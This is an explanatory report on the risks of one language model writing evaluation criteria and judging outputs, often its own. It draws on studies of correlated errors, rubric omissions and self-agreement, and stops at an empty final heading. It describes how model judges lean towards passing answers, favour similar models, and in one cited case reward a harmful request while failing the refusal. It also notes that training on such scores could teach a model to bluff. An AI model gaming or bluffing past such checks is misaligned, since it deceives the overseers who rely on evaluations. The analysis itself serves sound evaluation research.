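# Risks of letting one model both write the evaluation criteria and apply them

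## The three roles in a model-run evaluation

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Someone has to judge the quality of its output before anyone relies on it. Developers now often use a language model for this too, which researchers call LLM-as-a-judge. In a growing number of systems, the judging model also writes the criteria, and sometimes the same model produced the output being judged. If a model misses a mistake while answering, it may also fail to cover that mistake in the criteria, or overlook it when applying them, and so give a bad answer a good score.

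Google Cloud sells an evaluation service of this kind, and its documentation gives an example. A user asks a model for a four-sentence summary of an article on renewable energy, in an optimistic tone. The service turns the request into three pass-or-fail criteria: the response summarises the article, has exactly four sentences, and keeps an optimistic tone. The model's summary describes growth in solar and wind power, cheaper clean energy and a bright future, then ends with a sentence about problems with the electricity grid. The service marks each criterion separately. The summary passes on content and length but fails on tone because of the last sentence, so it scores 66.7%.

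The worked case does not identify the model that wrote the summary. In the sample code on the same page, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, writes the answers. According to Google Cloud's *Details for managed rubric-based metrics*, the metric in that code uses six calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash to write and apply its criteria. A developer who copies the sample therefore uses one model to answer the prompts, set the criteria, and grade the answers.

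### Generator, criteria writer and judge

That developer has given the model three jobs. The *generator* is the model whose output is being evaluated. The *criteria writer* decides what an output must satisfy, and the *judge* decides whether a particular output satisfies it. Each of these two roles can be filled by a person or a model. The criteria writer usually gives the judge a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria.

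*EvoLM* (2026), which presents a method for training models on rubric scores, has a compact notation for the traffic between the roles. Given a question $q$, the generator produces an answer $a$. The criteria writer produces a rubric $r = \rho(q)$. The judge takes all three and returns a score $s = J(q, r, a)$ between 0 and 1. The inputs matter here. The criteria writer works from the question alone, so the rubric is a forecast of what could go wrong with answers to it, and a mistake peculiar to one answer gets a criterion only if the writer foresaw it. The judge does see the answer, but its task is to check that answer against $r$. (Some systems show the criteria writer sample answers first, which has its own drawbacks.)

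Papers use different names for these roles. Those on reinforcement learning call the generator the "policy". Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, call the criteria writer the "rubric generator", which is easy to confuse with the generator, and call the judge the "criterion evaluator". Other papers call the judge a "verifier" or a "grader". Shan and Shao also distinguish a rubric written for one prompt from a *constitution*, a fixed set of principles that applies to every prompt. Whoever writes a constitution is also a criteria writer. Some developers have a model use a constitution to criticise and revise its own answers.

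### Forms of judging

In pairwise comparison, the judge receives an instruction and two responses and picks the better response (*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, 2025). A developer can't tell from this choice whether either response is good enough, because the judge picks a winner even when both are defective.

In direct scoring, the judge gives a single response a numerical score. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, giving its reasoning before the score. The rubric consists only of those three words, so the judge must decide during scoring how much an inaccuracy counts against an otherwise clear and helpful answer. The judge therefore does part of the criteria writer's job, no matter who wrote the prompt.

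In rubric-based judging, the judge assesses one criterion at a time. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for such evaluations, sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call to reduce the chance that a good impression on one point affects the verdict on another. Each criterion calls for a yes or no, a level on an ordered scale, or an unordered category, and the judge may also answer that it cannot assess the item. For this report, the main advantage of a rubric is that a person can read the written list of criteria and look for what is missing.

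Some systems mix these forms. AWS's *Rubric Based Judge* describes an evaluation model that Amazon built on Nova 2.0 Lite. The model writes weighted criteria for each prompt, scores two responses on every criterion, and then outputs a preference between them, which is the final verdict. AWS calls the weighted scores "observability tools", so readers can't be certain that the rubric explains the verdict.

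### The weighted score

When the rubric does decide the result, someone has to turn a column of verdicts into one number. The usual formula is a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as satisfied and 0 if not. Google's 66.7% is the case where all weights are equal. Suppose instead that the criteria writer had produced a fuller rubric for the renewable-energy summary, with these (invented) weights:

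| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim matches the article | 4 | yes | 4 |
| The summary covers the article's main points | 3 | yes | 3 |
| It has exactly four sentences | 2 | yes | 2 |
| The tone is optimistic throughout | 1 | no | 0 |

The score is 9/10, or 0.9. With equal weights it would be 0.75.

Systems calculate the score differently. AWS converts a mark on a five-point scale to a fraction by subtracting one and dividing by four, so a 4 counts as 0.75. Rao and Callison-Burch allow negative weights for things a response should not do. They subtract penalties from the numerator, count only positive weights in the denominator, and keep the result between 0 and 1. If the summary also triggered a penalty of 3, its score would drop from 0.9 to 0.6. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) mostly avoids the sum and passes an output only if every check gets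 a yes. Even without the penalty, the summary fails under that rule, though its 0.9 would clear a pass mark of 0.8. The criteria writer or the system's designer usually makes these choices, and a model that sets the weights also determines how much each kind of mistake lowers the score.

### Who holds which role

In the most concentrated arrangement, one model fills all three roles. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, train an agent called SERA that splits a task into subtasks and hands each to a fresh copy of itself. Before the copy starts, the parent writes a weighted rubric for the subtask, which is then frozen so that the parent cannot fit it to the result. After the copy finishes, a separate call to the same model scores the work. If the copy did not complete the subtask, the score is zero regardless of the individual criteria. The environment checks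 the finished task as a whole, and an outside verifier or judge helps to train the rubric writing, but in ordinary use only the model itself grades the subtasks.

Amazon's rubric judge both writes the criteria and applies them, but the user supplies the responses, typically one from a baseline model and one from a customised model. For ResearcherBench, a benchmark of 65 questions about AI research, experienced AI researchers wrote the 931 weighted criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch had two language models apply these criteria to reports from three commercial research agents.

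A program can also do the judging. Google's service accepts a Python function as a metric, and a few lines of code can count the sentences in a summary more reliably than a language model does. Writing a function that measures optimism is much harder. If a model wrote the function, a model is still the criteria writer, even though code does the judging.

| Arrangement | Generator | Criteria writer | Judge | Example |
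|---|---|---|---|---|
| All roles in one model | Model A | Model A | Model A | SERA (Lyu and colleagues) |
| Criteria and judging in one model, output from another | Model B | Model A | Model A | Amazon's rubric judge (AWS) |
| Human criteria, model judge | Model B | Experts | Model A | ResearcherBench, as Rao and Callison-Burch ran it |
| Program-checked criteria | Any model | Whoever writes the code | A program | Custom Python functions (Google Cloud) |

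### Why developers combine the roles

Criteria written by experts are expensive. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubric methods, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) cite HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 dialogues. They call this approach prohibitively expensive, and a company that changes its product every few weeks won't repeat it each time. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) say it is increasingly common to use a cheaper method, in which the judge writes a rubric on the spot from the prompt, without human annotation.

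Bringing in a second, stronger model costs money too. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training method in which an outside model researches each question and writes a rubric for it. Because constant calls to a closed commercial model are expensive, the method can instead have the model in training write the rubrics that supply the rewards for its next round. Lyu and colleagues give a similar reason for SERA. Its tasks branch into trees of subtasks, and scoring each subtask reliably from outside would require a verifier or judge call at every branch.

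Speed and fit are also reasons to have a model write the criteria. Google recommends writing new criteria for each prompt over using a fixed list, and describes this as typically the fastest way to get started. A requirement such as "exactly four sentences" matters for one request and is irrelevant to the next, so it doesn't belong on a fixed list. The argument for fit is even stronger for SERA, because the agent invents the subtasks and no expert could have written criteria for them in advance. For some systems, the realistic alternative to a model-written rubric is a much vaguer check or none at all.

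### What "the same model" can mean

Two roles can share a context, a set of weights, or only a model family, so a developer who separates them in one of these ways may not have separated them in the others.

A *context* is the text available to a model during a call, such as the instructions, the documents and its own earlier reasoning. If a user asks a model to check the answer it has just given, the generator and judge share a context, so the judge reads the answer along with the rest of the conversation, including any justification the generator gave for a shortcut.

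*Weights* are the numerical values that a model acquires in training. Two calls with separate contexts can still run on the same weights. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a tutorial for Anthropic's agent platform, provides an example. One agent drafts a business brief, and the platform starts a separate grader with the same model and tools. The grader gets the brief and a human-written rubric but none of the writer's reasoning. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* suggests that users without a rubric give Claude, the company's model, a good example of the finished product and have it turn the example's merits into criteria. A user who follows that advice with Claude as writer and grader can end up with all three roles on one set of weights, despite the separate contexts.

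A *model family* is a group of models from one developer that share a base model, training data or training method. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Claude Opus 5.5 writes the rubrics by default and Claude Sonnet 5.5 judges, so the two roles use different weights from the same family. Models in different roles can also share a family in setups that look well separated. One of Rao and Callison-Burch's two judges on ResearcherBench was Gemini 3 Flash, and one of the three systems it judged was Gemini DeepResearch.

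A fresh context keeps earlier reasoning from swaying the judge, but it doesn't correct errors in the model's weights. A model that learned a wrong date in training may well repeat it in a new conversation. Another model from the same family may or may not have learned the same wrong date.

### Omission and false pass

Suppose the renewable-energy article actually reported a decline in wind power. The summary's statement that both solar and wind grew is then wrong on a central fact, so the correct verdict on the first criterion in the four-item rubric is no, and the correct score is 5/10.

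The judge marked that criterion yes, which gave a score of 0.9. This is a *false pass*, in which a criterion covers the defect but the judge marks that criterion as satisfied. If the criteria writer had instead left out the first item, the remaining three would have a total weight of 6, the summary would earn 5, and the score would be 0.83. This is an *omission*, in which the defect passes because no criterion covers it. With a pass mark of 0.8, both cases are an *undetected failure*, a defective output that the evaluation passes. If every item must pass, the summary fails for its tone in both cases, but if a developer corrects only the tone, it will pass with the false claim still in it.

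*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates omission with a response that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The model-written rubric covers only the capital, so the response gets full marks. In the paper's other example, a criterion covers the definition of convergence but is worded so loosely that a wrong definition satisfies it. This is also best counted as an omission, because a careful judge applying the criterion as written would still pass the response.

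The boundary between the roles isn't always clear. Nowicki and Bhat warn that by default a grader tends to approve everything. Told to check that a brief on electric-car charging "covers demand charges" (fees based on peak power use), a grader can pass it after finding any paragraph on the subject. They recommend a more specific criterion that requires the brief to state a dollar figure per kilowatt or a share of operating cost. Better criteria can thus prevent some lax verdicts. It is harder for a better judge to make up for weak criteria, because even a careful judge that keeps to the rubric will pass a defect that no criterion covers. If one model both writes and applies the criteria, a single gap in what it has learned can lead it to omit a criterion on one occasion and wrongly pass a defect on another, so the probability of an undetected failure depends on how often its errors in the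 two roles coincide.

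## How shared errors become undetected failures

Two rates determine how many defects an evaluation misses. Let $m$ be the chance of omission, and let $s$ be the chance of a false pass when a criterion does cover the defect. Both are conditional on the generator having made the error. Of all defects, a share $m$ passes before the judge has any say. The judge can catch the remaining $1-m$, and misses a share $s$ of them. The total share of defects that pass is therefore

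$$U = m + (1-m)s$$

The same formula can be written as $1-U = (1-m)(1-s)$, because the evaluation catches a defect only if the criteria cover it and the judge then gets it right. This assumes that one "no" is enough to fail an output. Under a weighted average, a defect can also pass because its criterion carries little weight, so the true share of undetected defects is higher than $U$.

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of which have one defect each, and the judge never fails a sound output. In the first case, the criteria writer and judge are different models from the generator. In the second, one model generates the outputs, writes the criteria and judges, and both $m$ and $s$ are higher.

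| | $m$ | $s$ | Pass by omission | Pass by false pass | Total passing | Reported defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 0.3 | 0.2 | 30 | 14 | 44 | 5.6% |
| One model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 50 | 20 | 70 | 3.0% |

The outputs are the same in both rows, and 10% of them are defective. But the reported defect rate falls from 5.6% to 3.0%, which a developer could easily mistake for an improvement. Fixing only one role has limited benefit, because even with a perfect judge, the second evaluation would miss 50 defects, more than the first misses with its imperfect judge.

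For given error rates, the fewest defects get through when the model omits criteria for the same defects it would wrongly pass as judge. Suppose the writer omits criteria for 30 of 100 defects, and the judge would miss 20 of the 100 even with a complete rubric. Then 30 defects get through if the judge's 20 are all among the writer's 30, and 50 get through if none are. The harm comes from the writer's or the judge's errors coinciding with the generator's errors, since either coincidence is enough for a defect to pass.

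### Why one model can raise both rates

A model that misses 20% of defects when judging answers in general may miss a much larger share of the defects in its own answers, because those are concentrated on points where the model has learned something wrong.

Suppose a model has wrongly learned that a certain drug is safe to take with alcohol, and tells a patient so. If the same model writes the criteria, it is less likely to require a warning about alcohol, so $m$ goes up. If an expert instead supplies the criterion "the advice is medically accurate", the model repeats its error when it checks the advice, so $s$ goes up. If the expert writes "the answer warns against alcohol", the judge only has to look for a warning, and its error about the drug matters much less. The criteria writer can therefore partly control how much $s$ depends on the judge's knowledge.

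Many errors are occasional slips rather than gaps in what the model has learned. A model that drops a minus sign in one attempt out of twenty will usually get the sign right when it checks the calculation in a new call, so sharing weights between the generator and the checker does little harm in such cases. The size of the problem depends on what proportion of the generator's errors come from gaps, which surely varies a lot between tasks.

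### The joint error formula

Correlation gives a way to put a number on this. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard result for the chance that two models are both wrong:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_1 e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two error rates, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors, counting each answer as 1 if wrong and 0 if right. The first term is the value if the errors were independent. The second is the covariance of the errors, which equals $\rho$ times the product of their standard deviations.

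Suppose two models are each wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 9% of questions. With $\rho = 0.25$, the second term adds $0.25 \times 0.21$, or about 5 points, bringing the total to about 14%. Dividing by $e_1$ gives the chance that the second model errs when the first has erred, which is the number that matters for an evaluation. It is 30% under independence and 47.5% with the correlation. If the first model is the generator and the second is the judge, $s$ has risen from 0.3 to 0.475 although the judge is no less accurate overall. The same calculation applies to the criteria writer and $m$.

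Two models can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, the models have error rates of 10% and 5%. Both are wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and 5% of the time if all of the better model's errors are shared, a tenfold difference with no change in either model's accuracy. So a developer who knows only how accurate the generator and the judge are, however precisely, knows rather little about how many errors will get through.

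### How often models make the same mistake

The largest body of data comes from multiple-choice tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) collected the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong. On Helm the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random picks among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

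Kim and colleagues ran a regression to see what predicts agreement on errors. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to agreement and a shared base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5.5. In both datasets, more accurate pairs agreed more on their errors, even when the models had different developers. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. The fact that a judge comes from a different developer is therefore weak evidence that it makes different errors.

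Kim and colleagues also used single models as judges by treating one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because wrong answers that matched the judge's counted as right. The inflation was often largest for models from the judge's own developer. This test is rather artificial, though, because a real judge reads the answer and its reasoning, and may detect a mistake it would have made itself.

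The 60% figure can't be used as $\rho$ because it doesn't measure how often both models are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) expresses the rate at which a pair shares a wrong answer, among cases where at least one model is wrong, as the chance that both are wrong multiplied by the chance that they then give the same answer. A yes-or-no criterion has only one wrong answer, so the second factor is always 1 and the rate depends only on how often both models are wrong.

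### Correcting for accuracy

Two good models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a similarity measure, CAPA, that removes this effect:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

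The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average chance that the two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree if their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. For example, two hypothetical models with 70% accuracy on four-option questions should agree on $0.49 + 0.09/3 = 52\%$ of them. If they agree on 70%, then $\kappa_p = 0.18/0.48$, or about 0.38. A value of zero would mean that they agree no more often than independent models would.

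Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked the free-text answers of 39 models to questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge benchmark, as right or wrong without seeing a reference answer. The models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which was used to measure their true accuracy and their similarity to each judge. Similarity and judge score correlated strongly, at 0.84 on average. Much of this comes from accuracy, since accurate models both resemble a good judge and give more correct answers. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

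Goel and colleagues also compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' regression. Using better models reduces errors, which lowers both terms of the joint error formula at most realistic error rates, but the errors that remain may be harder for another model to catch.

All of this evidence is correlational. None of the experiments made a model less similar to its judge while holding the model's ability fixed, as a causal test would require. The similarity scores also come from multiple-choice answers, where a wrong answer is easy to define, but most rubrics apply to long texts.

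### Measuring the joint error directly

A November 2026 study by Gorbett and colleagues measures something closer to the quantity in the formula. They gave true and false claims from five datasets to 15 open-weight models and asked whether each claim was true. The models came from five families and had between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. The study covers 498 combinations of model pair and dataset. Its main measure is *false agreement*, the share of false claims that both models accept.

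In their text answers, both models in a pair accepted 30.2% of false claims. Much of this came from a general tendency to answer yes, so Gorbett and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. They then adjusted each model's threshold so that it accepted claims as often as its probe did. This reduced false agreement to 13.3%. Independent errors would have produced 9.3 points of that, and correlation added the other 4.0. The correlation averaged 0.25, the value used in the worked example above. False agreement between probes was lower, at 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers.

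Pairing probes from different model families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but barely changed false agreement, which went from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other. Under the formula, correlation accounted for only about half of false agreement, so reducing it by a quarter or so removes about one percentage point, and a slightly less accurate partner can cancel that. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer choosing a judge learns much more from measuring a particular pair than from knowing the names of the two families.

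Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they share at least one error. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false, but this check could prove only 2% to 11% false. It misses cases where both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, because those answers are consistent with each other.

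The main limitation is that the models judged fixed claims from existing datasets, answering in one word with reasoning switched off. Gorbett and colleagues say errors may correlate more when a model judges another model's output, but they did not test this or have a model judge its own output.

### Wrong answers that are easy to give

Some of this agreement may come from the questions rather than the models. People who get the capital of Australia wrong tend to say Sydney. If Sydney attracts 80% of wrong answers and two other options attract 10% each, two models that err independently will give the same wrong answer 66% of the time when both are wrong ($0.8^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2$). That is more than the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on Helm. Their baseline of one third assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting. They acknowledge this, and that some questions are harder than others.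 CAPA makes the same assumption about wrong options.

Tieman and Markou corrected for wrong options that tempt models in general. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 models' wrong answers to estimate how often two wrong models would choose the same answer to each question, then subtracted this expected agreement from the pair's actual agreement. They compared what was left with a measure of how differently the two models write, based on how well a compression program can use one model's response to shorten the other's. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, with an average correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The effect is modest, but tempting options can't easily explain it, so some of the shared error seems to come from the models themselves. They also used the measure to pick five-model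 panels, which gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under majority vote, compared with 12.7 for panels of similar accuracy.

Difficulty is the other candidate. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. In the joint error formula, with both error rates at 0.3, that gives 17% instead of 14%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. By a standard formula for correlated samples, nine votes with this correlation carry as much information as

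$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

independent ones. To test whether hard items explain this, Kohli grouped the items by how much 100 human annotators had disagreed on them, and simulated judges that err independently within each group. Difficulty in this sense explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, or 13.5% with finer groups. This doesn't fully settle the matter, because an item can be easy for people and hard for every language model. Also, "wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of annotators, on a sample that deliberately included many contested items.

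Rubric criteria can be a source of shared error. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave identical criterion texts to several judges, including Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing reasoning. They selected 84 of Jev's most confident errors, all on criteria with graded levels, and checked three language models' verdicts on the same items. The language models had given the same wrong verdict in 96% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from their usual verdict patterns. For a second classifier, from another company, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

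Rao and Callison-Burch can't say whether the shared errors arise because the judges share assumptions from training or because the human raters followed conventions that nobody wrote into the criteria. Where they had several raters per item, most of Jev's confident errors were on items that the raters disagreed about. If unwritten conventions are the cause, a gap in the criteria looks like a fault in every judge, and replacing the judge won't help.

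When two models make the same error, the defect passes undetected whatever the reason, but the remedy depends on the cause. A second model can catch errors that only the first makes. If a question misleads every model, the remedy is a better criterion, an outside source or a person who knows the answer.

### Answering and judging are different tasks

There is good evidence that a model's knowledge carries over only partly from one role to another, although the argument so far has assumed that it does carry over. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 21 tasks. Each model first answered a set of questions, then judged whether other models' answers to the same questions were correct.

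Once Lin and colleagues held constant whether the judged answer was right, the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging it correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases, and never reached 0.5. Without that control, knowing the answer seemed to matter much more. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had a judging score of 89 (out of 100) on questions it had answered correctly and 33 on those it had not. But the questions a judge gets right tend to be ones that other models also get right, and judges do well on correct answers because they lean towards saying "correct". On average, they called answers correct 11 to 22 percentage points more often than was justified.

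The best argument against assuming that a model makes the same errors in both roles is that reading a worked answer is a different task from producing one. A model may spot a faulty step in an argument that it couldn't have constructed. The correlation between its errors in the two roles clearly isn't close to 1, because self-review would then be pointless.

Still, even a weak correlation can be unsafe. On MMLU-Pro, the correlations ran from about 0.13 to 0.29. They aren't quite the $\rho$ of the joint error formula, since they include correct answers that the judge wrongly rejected, but they are of similar size, and a $\rho$ of 0.25 was enough to raise the joint error from 9% to 14%. The lean towards "correct" is a further problem because it raises $s$ for every defect, whether or not the judge has the relevant knowledge, and so would affect a judge from another family too. The judged answers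 came from three mostly weaker models, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model judges its own mistakes. I expect the correlation to be higher in that case, but I can't tell from these data by how much.

The correlation also depends on whether the judge refers to its own answer. When Lin and colleagues gave each judge its earlier answer as a reference, the correlation between answering and judging rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. On MMLU-Pro, this improved judging by models that had answered more than half of the questions correctly. But a judge whose own answer is wrong may reject a correct answer or pass a wrong one that matches its own. A developer who tells a judge to solve the problem first may therefore get a more accurate judge whose errors are closer to the generator's.

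In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked each of ten models to produce something with a given property, and then asked the same model whether its output had that property. For example, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, and then solve the new question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 on this test and GPT-5.2 only 0.13. Across 3,951 such trials, agreement varied widely between models and between tests. The same model can evidently apply the same idea quite differently in two separate calls.

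Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models' self-agreement scores with how often each model reproduced physician-confirmed clinical mistakes. The models that agreed with themselves more also made more of these mistakes, even after controlling for their accuracy on medical exam questions ($p = 0.036$). With only ten models and no experimental control, this evidence is suggestive at best. Within a single model, self-agreement on a medical concept did not predict mistakes on that concept ($p = 0.66$), so a developer can't use it to find the model's weak spots. The clinical data also show only which mistakes the models made, not whether the same models would have passed them on review. Still, the result weakens a common reason for trusting self-review, which is the belief that a model that reliably endorses its own work must be doing good work.

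## What models leave out when they write criteria

The chance of an omission, $m$, is harder to measure than the chance of a false pass. A researcher can check a judge's verdict by rereading the response, but can notice a missing criterion only by knowing what belonged on the list. Researchers usually have experts write a rubric for the same task and compare it with the model's.

### The same judge with three rubrics

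*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on 1,147 pairs of responses from existing datasets covering chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. Human labels mark one response in each pair as better, and the judge has to pick it. For each instruction, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, usually into four to six items.

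Each judge compared pairs of responses under three conditions: no rubric, a rubric it had written from the instruction, and the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge picked the better response.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
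| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

A coin flip would score 50%. GPT-5.1 gained 3 points from its own rubric and another 28 from the human one. The gap between a model's own rubric and the human one was at least 22 points for every model, and was nearly as large for stronger models as for weaker ones.

Zhang and colleagues also measured what share of the human criteria a model finds. They took rubrics from five published prompting methods and counted two criteria as a match only if they would pass and fail essentially the same responses. The methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Writing more criteria helped only a little. One method averaged 4.4 criteria per task and recovered 35%, while another averaged 13.2 and recovered 40%.

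The gap was widest on the 80 or so safety pairs. With its own rubrics, Gemini 3 Flash picked the better response in 25% to 29% of them, depending on the prompting method, compared with 89% to 91% with human rubrics. In one case, a user asks for a graphic description of a real singer's headless body. The human rubric requires a refusal, but the model-written one requires dialogue and sensory detail, so under the model's rubric the response that complies passes and the refusal fails.

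More computation didn't help the models write better rubrics. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy went from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed near 57%. Rounds of self-revision changed either model's accuracy by about a point at most. With just two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4%, 17 points more than with a full rubric of its own. If omissions were random, some of the 32 samples should have included the missing criteria, so the flat accuracy suggests that the models consistently omit the same ones. However, a good criterion that appeared in one sample could also have been lost among weak ones from the other 31.

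### Two inverted verdicts

One instruction in RubricBench asks for generic Java code that converts SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and handles "all the cases". The annotators considered full coverage unrealistic, so their rubric requires the response to say so, define which queries it supports, and implement those. The model-written rubric instead requires a particular parsing library, a particular design pattern and complete coverage.

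Response A is a partial converter that claims to handle everything. Response B explains that full conversion isn't feasible and offers code for a stated subset. B wins under the human rubric, but A wins under the model's rubric because B fails for being incomplete and no criterion checks whether A's claim is true.

The other instruction reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the response to point out what is missing, avoid guessing a figure, and ask the user for the information. The model-written rubric checks whether the calculation is correct given its assumptions, so a response that assumes 3% passes, while one that asks for the rate fails because it contains no number. If the user means a lump sum with yearly compounding, it grows to about 291,000 at 3% and 519,000 at 5%, and a judge that checks only the arithmetic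 would pass either answer.

In both cases, the omission lets a bad answer pass. A criterion that assumes the request is answerable also fails an honest answer that says it isn't. The formula for $U$ counts only the bad answers that pass, so a developer who measures only $U$ would miss the honest answers that fail. A model trained on such scores would learn to bluff when a request can't be answered.

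### What the gap does and doesn't prove

Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, favouring those in which the worse response was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone, so the percentages aren't error rates for ordinary use. This selection is probably why two of the judges did worse than chance without a rubric. The benefit of a human rubric is likely to be smaller on typical pairs.

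The models may also have had worse instructions than the annotators. The own-rubric scores in the table match those for a prompting method called OpenRubric, which prompts the model for a checklist of whether a response "strictly and accurately follows all directives". Taken literally, this prompt gives a model little reason to add a criterion that rewards refusing or questioning the instruction. The annotators' guidelines covered safety and unstated requirements. Other prompting methods did little better on the safety pairs, so the prompt is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but a developer should try a better prompt before concluding that the model can't write the criterion.

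A smaller experiment gives the best evidence that the criteria are at fault. On 100 of the pairs, two people and a Gemini model each judged with Gemini's rubrics and with human ones:

| | Gemini's rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini as judge | 54% | 83% |
| People as judges | 61% | 92% |

Changing the rubric raised accuracy by about 30 points for both kinds of judge, while changing the judge raised it by only 7 to 9 points, which could be chance in a sample of this size. Nobody judged the pairs without a rubric, so the experiment can't show whether Gemini's criteria misled the human judges or just failed to help them.

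Humans supplied both the preference labels and the reference rubrics, so a human-written rubric has the advantage of reflecting tastes similar to those behind the labels. On the savings question, some users would prefer an estimate with a clearly stated assumption to a request for more information, but a model-written rubric that allowed such an estimate would count as wrong.

Zhang and colleagues call 54% to 76% of the model-written criteria "hallucinated". The label is misleading because it covers every criterion without a match in the human rubric, and a list of five essentials omits many sensible requirements. In a separate test, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary individual criteria were. It put 18% of the model-written criteria and 10% of the human ones in the lowest category, for irrelevant or invented requirements. Most of the unmatched criteria are therefore probably relevant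 but less important than the ones they displaced.

RubricBench's main limitation on role separation is that no model judged with another model's rubric, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from one model holding both roles. The gap was similar for models from four developers, which suggests that a rubric from a different company's model would leave out many of the same criteria, but this would need to be tested.

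### Other benchmarks

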